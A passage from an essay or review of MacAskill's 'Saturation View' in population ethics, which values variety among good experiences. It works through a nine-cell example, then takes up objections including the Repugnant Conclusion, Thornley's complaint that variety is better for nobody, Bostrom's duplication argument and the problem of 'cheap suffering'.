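MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel with tiny lamps behind it. Each good experience sends current to the lamp at its own place on the wheel and to lamps nearby. The current at a place s is

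I⁺(s) = Σ uᵢ · σ(tᵢ, s),

where uᵢ is the well-being in an experience, tᵢ is its type, and σ is a weight that is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 beyond a limited distance. Forethought's draft calls this current "intensity".

A function φ converts intensity to brightness. It is concave, so each addition counts for less than the one before, and it never exceeds 1. Bad experiences have a separate intensity, I⁻. The value of a world is

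V = ∫ C(s) · [φ(I⁺(s)) − φ(I⁻(s))] ds,

where C(s) is the most value that each place can contribute. We work out how brightly good experiences light each place, subtract the brightness from bad experiences, and add up the results over the map.

The limited distance is what gives variety its value. However many copies of an experience exist, they can light only their own neighbourhood.

### The nine-cell example

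MacAskill illustrates this with a map of nine cells in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types that always involve substantial well-being or suffering. An experience of one of these types spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and all the cells touching it, including diagonally. A corner type therefore reaches four cells and a type in the middle of a side reaches six. The centre cell is for experiences close to neutral, which light only that cell. Every cell can contribute up to 1, and

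φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

Suppose a population has two red experiences worth 3 and 5, a purple one worth 6 and a turquoise one worth −4. Red is in a corner, purple is beside it in the middle of a side, and turquoise is in another corner. Red adds 8/4 = 2 units of intensity to each of four cells. Purple adds 6/6 = 1 unit to each of six cells, including all four that red reaches. Turquoise adds 4/4 = 1 unit of negative intensity to each of its four cells.

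| Cells | Intensity | Brightness per cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells that red and purple both light | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Two cells that only purple lights | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four cells that turquoise affects | 1 (negative) | 0.5 | −2 |

The total is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 2. (Turquoise shares some cells with the others, but the view calculates good and bad separately.)

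A world with a single type can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies of that type it contains, whereas a varied world can approach 9. If 96 units of well-being all go to one type in the middle of a side, each of six cells has an intensity of 16 and the world is worth about 5.6. If we divide the same 96 units equally among the eight outer types, the world is worth about 8.1.

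This example exaggerates how soon copies lose value. In an empty world, one purple experience worth 6 adds 3, but a second adds only 1. MacAskill's preferred version would have trillions of trillions of cells or more, and each experience would light only a tiny part of the map. φ would stay close to a straight line until there were enormous numbers of near-copies. He suggests functions such as x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when a place is at half its maximum brightness. In a world like ours, this version would rank most outcomes almost exactly as the total view does.

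### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He also described a series of small improvements that seems to lead to it. We start with many excellent lives, make them slightly better and add a vast number of barely good ones. Then we even out everyone's well-being, raising the average slightly, so that everyone has a life barely worth living.

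The second step fails on the nine-cell view because evening out well-being would eliminate eight of the nine types. If the first population contains huge numbers of every outer type, its value is close to 9. Adding 10¹⁰⁰ lives with a well-being of 0.001 makes the world a little better by adding value in the centre cell. But a population that contains only such lives has value only in that cell, so its total is below 1.

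The argument depends on what MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, the assumption that barely good experiences, however many there are, can cover only a limited part of the range of possible experiences. Without this assumption, valuing variety could still favour a large population of barely good lives. Livermore imagines such a population, whose lives are barely worth living but extraordinarily varied, and grants that heteric welfarism might rank it above a smaller population of excellent lives.

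One of MacAskill's two defenses of the assumption is that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight or awe, are never just barely good. This is plausible for experiences but not for whole lives, because a life can combine great joys with miseries that almost cancel them out. Applied to experiences, the view still allows a huge population of such "rollercoaster" lives to be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. MacAskill doesn't find this result repugnant.

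MacAskill's other defence is that the map is meant to capture variety worth having, so our moral judgements can help decide its shape, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the map for being calibrated to moral intuitions and not based on independent facts. Many moral theories are partly built this way, but it weakens his fourth argument, because if he draws the map to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, its success in doing so is little evidence that variety is valuable.

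Under the Saturation View, as under the bounded functions discussed earlier, a tiny chance of an enormous population cannot outweigh a guaranteed utopia. No world on the nine-cell map can be worth more than 9, so a guaranteed world worth 8 is better than any gamble with less than an 8/9 chance of something good and otherwise nothing.

### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety. Turning Homogeneity into Variety would make some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. Those people wouldn't care if we told them that the universe was now more varied.

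MacAskill replies that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for each person. If we rule out all such claims, we also have to deny that art, knowledge or nature has any value beyond its effect on well-being. He adds that we accept similar sacrifices within a life. When Ruth hears a new piece slightly less good than her favourite quartet, she could complain that she missed the best possible evening, but her life as a whole may be richer.

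The first reply shows that Thornley's principle is controversial, since many people think such things have value of their own. The second is less convincing, because Ruth lives her whole life and can benefit from its richness, whereas no one lives all the lives in a population. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we may all be living one life. Some utilitarians likewise hold that the boundaries between people have no deep importance. Someone who thinks those boundaries matter can accept the sacrifice within Ruth's life but reject it between people.

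*The Reified Referent*, a forum post, develops Thornley's objection with a starker case. Two people in sealed rooms will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world, yet the Saturation View ranks the first higher. The post argues that this ranking makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast, and that this spectator's preference has no moral importance because the spectator doesn't exist.

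The post also considers the reply that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's well-being either. It answers that adding up well-being is like counting votes, whereas valuing variety gives the imaginary spectator a vote of his own. A commenter responded that adding the votes, rather than combining them in some other way, is also a choice that none of the voters made.

The commenter is right, and the total view has a further difficulty of the same kind. It implies that a world with ten happy people is better than a world with only nine of them, even though the nine are no better off and nobody would have missed out if the tenth had never existed. A defender of the total view therefore can't reject the value of variety simply because it makes a world better without making anyone better off. She can still say that somebody feels the tenth person's happiness, while nobody feels the contrast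 between the rooms. That makes the total view seem more natural, but it doesn't prove that relations between people's experiences can't matter.

Another worry in the post is that valuing variety might encourage people to create more extremes of joy and misery. The Saturation View avoids the simplest form of this problem because well-being is not part of an experience's type, so making an experience more or less pleasant doesn't in itself add variety.

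### Whether a copy adds any experience

Another argument that copies matter less is that two identical brains may share one experience rather than have two. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this view Unification and the view that there are two experiences Duplication.

He argues for Duplication mainly from ethics. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would create no additional pain, so hedonists would have no reason to object. It is hard to believe that torturing a person would be any less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. Unification also has the strange implication that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

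Bostrom's arguments don't refute the Saturation View, because they concern how many experiences there are, while the view concerns how much those experiences are worth. The table shows how much value one more happy experience adds on each view when the world already contains one just like it.

| New experience | Total view with Duplication | Total view with Unification | Saturation View |
|---|---|---|---|
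| An exact copy | Full value | Nothing | Almost full value |
| The same, except for the shade of an object in the background | Full value | Full value | Almost full value |
| Something very different | Full value | Full value | Full value |

MacAskill considered basing his view on Unification but decided against it. If exact copies of a life added no value but near-copies did, the best future would consist of a huge number of nearly identical lives that differed in trivial details, which is not what people who value variety want. On his view, a second copy of a blissful life is almost as good as the first, and trivial differences between lives add almost no value.

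However, Bostrom's example of pain is still a problem for the Saturation View. If suffering also counts for less when there is enough of it, one more victim makes the world worse by a smaller amount when many similar victims already exist.

### Lives in other places and times

On the Saturation View, the value of a new life depends on lives that it will never affect. Suppose we can create a purple experience worth 6. In an otherwise empty world, it adds 3 to the total value. If its six cells already have an intensity of 99 each, it adds about 0.0006. To know what a happy life is worth, we may have to know how many similar lives there have been in ancient Egypt or in distant galaxies.

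Philosophers have often used this kind of dependence as an objection to rival theories. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) criticise a theory that adds up the average well-being of each generation, partly because the theory lets the value of adding a life depend on "intuitively irrelevant lives". Tarsney developed the Saturation View with MacAskill.

MacAskill answers that the dependence is unavoidable, because an experience can be distinctive only in relation to others. He also thinks it is less troubling than in other theories, because it arises only from similar lives, and only in huge numbers. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to take that into account before creating another.

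This makes the objection less serious for everyday decisions but doesn't remove it. A reader of the summary of *The Saturation View* pointed out that the Repugnant Conclusion also concerns enormous populations. If such cases count against the total view, they should count against the Saturation View too. Under that view, a deep and happy life that resembled enough others would add almost no value to the world, and nobody could know this without surveying distant galaxies.

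The extreme case is an infinite universe, in which Bostrom argues that every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Every human type would then occur infinitely often, and nothing we did could increase the value it contributes. MacAskill acknowledges that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards using numbers that include infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy life still makes an infinitesimal improvement.

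For practical purposes, it may be enough that we don't know whether the map is already full. If it is, none of our options is better than another by more than an infinitesimal amount, so our choices should depend on the possibility that it isn't. But this explains only why we should keep helping people. The view still implies that if the map is full, saving a child would make the world almost no better, which is very hard to accept.

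### Worlds full of suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view comes from very bad worlds. If suffering has the same limits as happiness, adding more suffering of a kind that is already common does little further harm. He calls this the problem of "cheap suffering".

Suppose that, in the nine-cell map, the world already contains so much suffering of one corner type that each of its four cells has a negative intensity of 999. This suffering makes the world worse by 3.996 out of a possible 4, so no amount of further suffering of that type can make it worse by more than 0.004. If the centre cell has no happiness in it yet, adding a single barely good life worth 0.005 improves the world by about 0.005. Creating that life together with a trillion tortured people whose suffering is of the same corner type would therefore improve the world.

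In Forethought's draft, MacAskill replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get faces a similar problem if we also maximise expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain enormous suffering. We could arrange to create one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. With a limit on badness, the trillion lives might add so little badness that we should take this gamble. He would also set the limit so high that additional suffering would count for little only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-identical victims.

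The reply is right about where the problem comes from, but we could keep the limit for happiness and let suffering add up without one. Livermore proposes something close to this. He thinks suffering should count equally whether it is common or rare, partly because more people suffering should always be worse than fewer, even if they all suffer in the same way.

MacAskill objects that if the total badness of suffering has no limit, tiny risks dominate everything. A guarantee of a billion galaxies of suffering could then be better than near-certain bliss with a minute chance of a vast number of barely bad lives. This is a serious drawback. Still, the patient who forgets her painful procedure each day seemed to need an anaesthetic as much on the hundredth day as on the first, and it is even harder to believe that a victim's pain matters less because strangers have felt the same. The case for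 variety among good lives doesn't require counting repeated suffering for less.

It is also unclear whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. MacAskill imagines one hell where everyone suffers a different torment and another where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in the first. He has a weak intuition that the varied hell is worse, although the people in it suffer slightly less on average. Many people would disagree, and MacAskill says his view could treat all suffering as a single type. Variety in torture would then be irrelevant, but if the total badness of suffering had a limit, additional suffering would still eventually count for very little.

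### Varied lives and people's goals

If variety across a population is good in itself, people who each want the best life for themselves may produce too little of it. Suppose everyone can choose between a life worth 10 and many different lives worth 9.9 each. Each person will choose the life worth 10, because one person's choice hardly affects how varied the world is, and everyone will end up living the same way. MacAskill compares variety to a public good. People who value it might all prefer an agreement under which different groups live differently, though each person would do slightly better by choosing the life worth 10.

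The people in the uniform world can have a rich set of goals, because the life they all choose could satisfy all five of Ruth's goals. Conversely, a population whose only final goal was to light up the map would fill its world with different things, as the beetle collector would.
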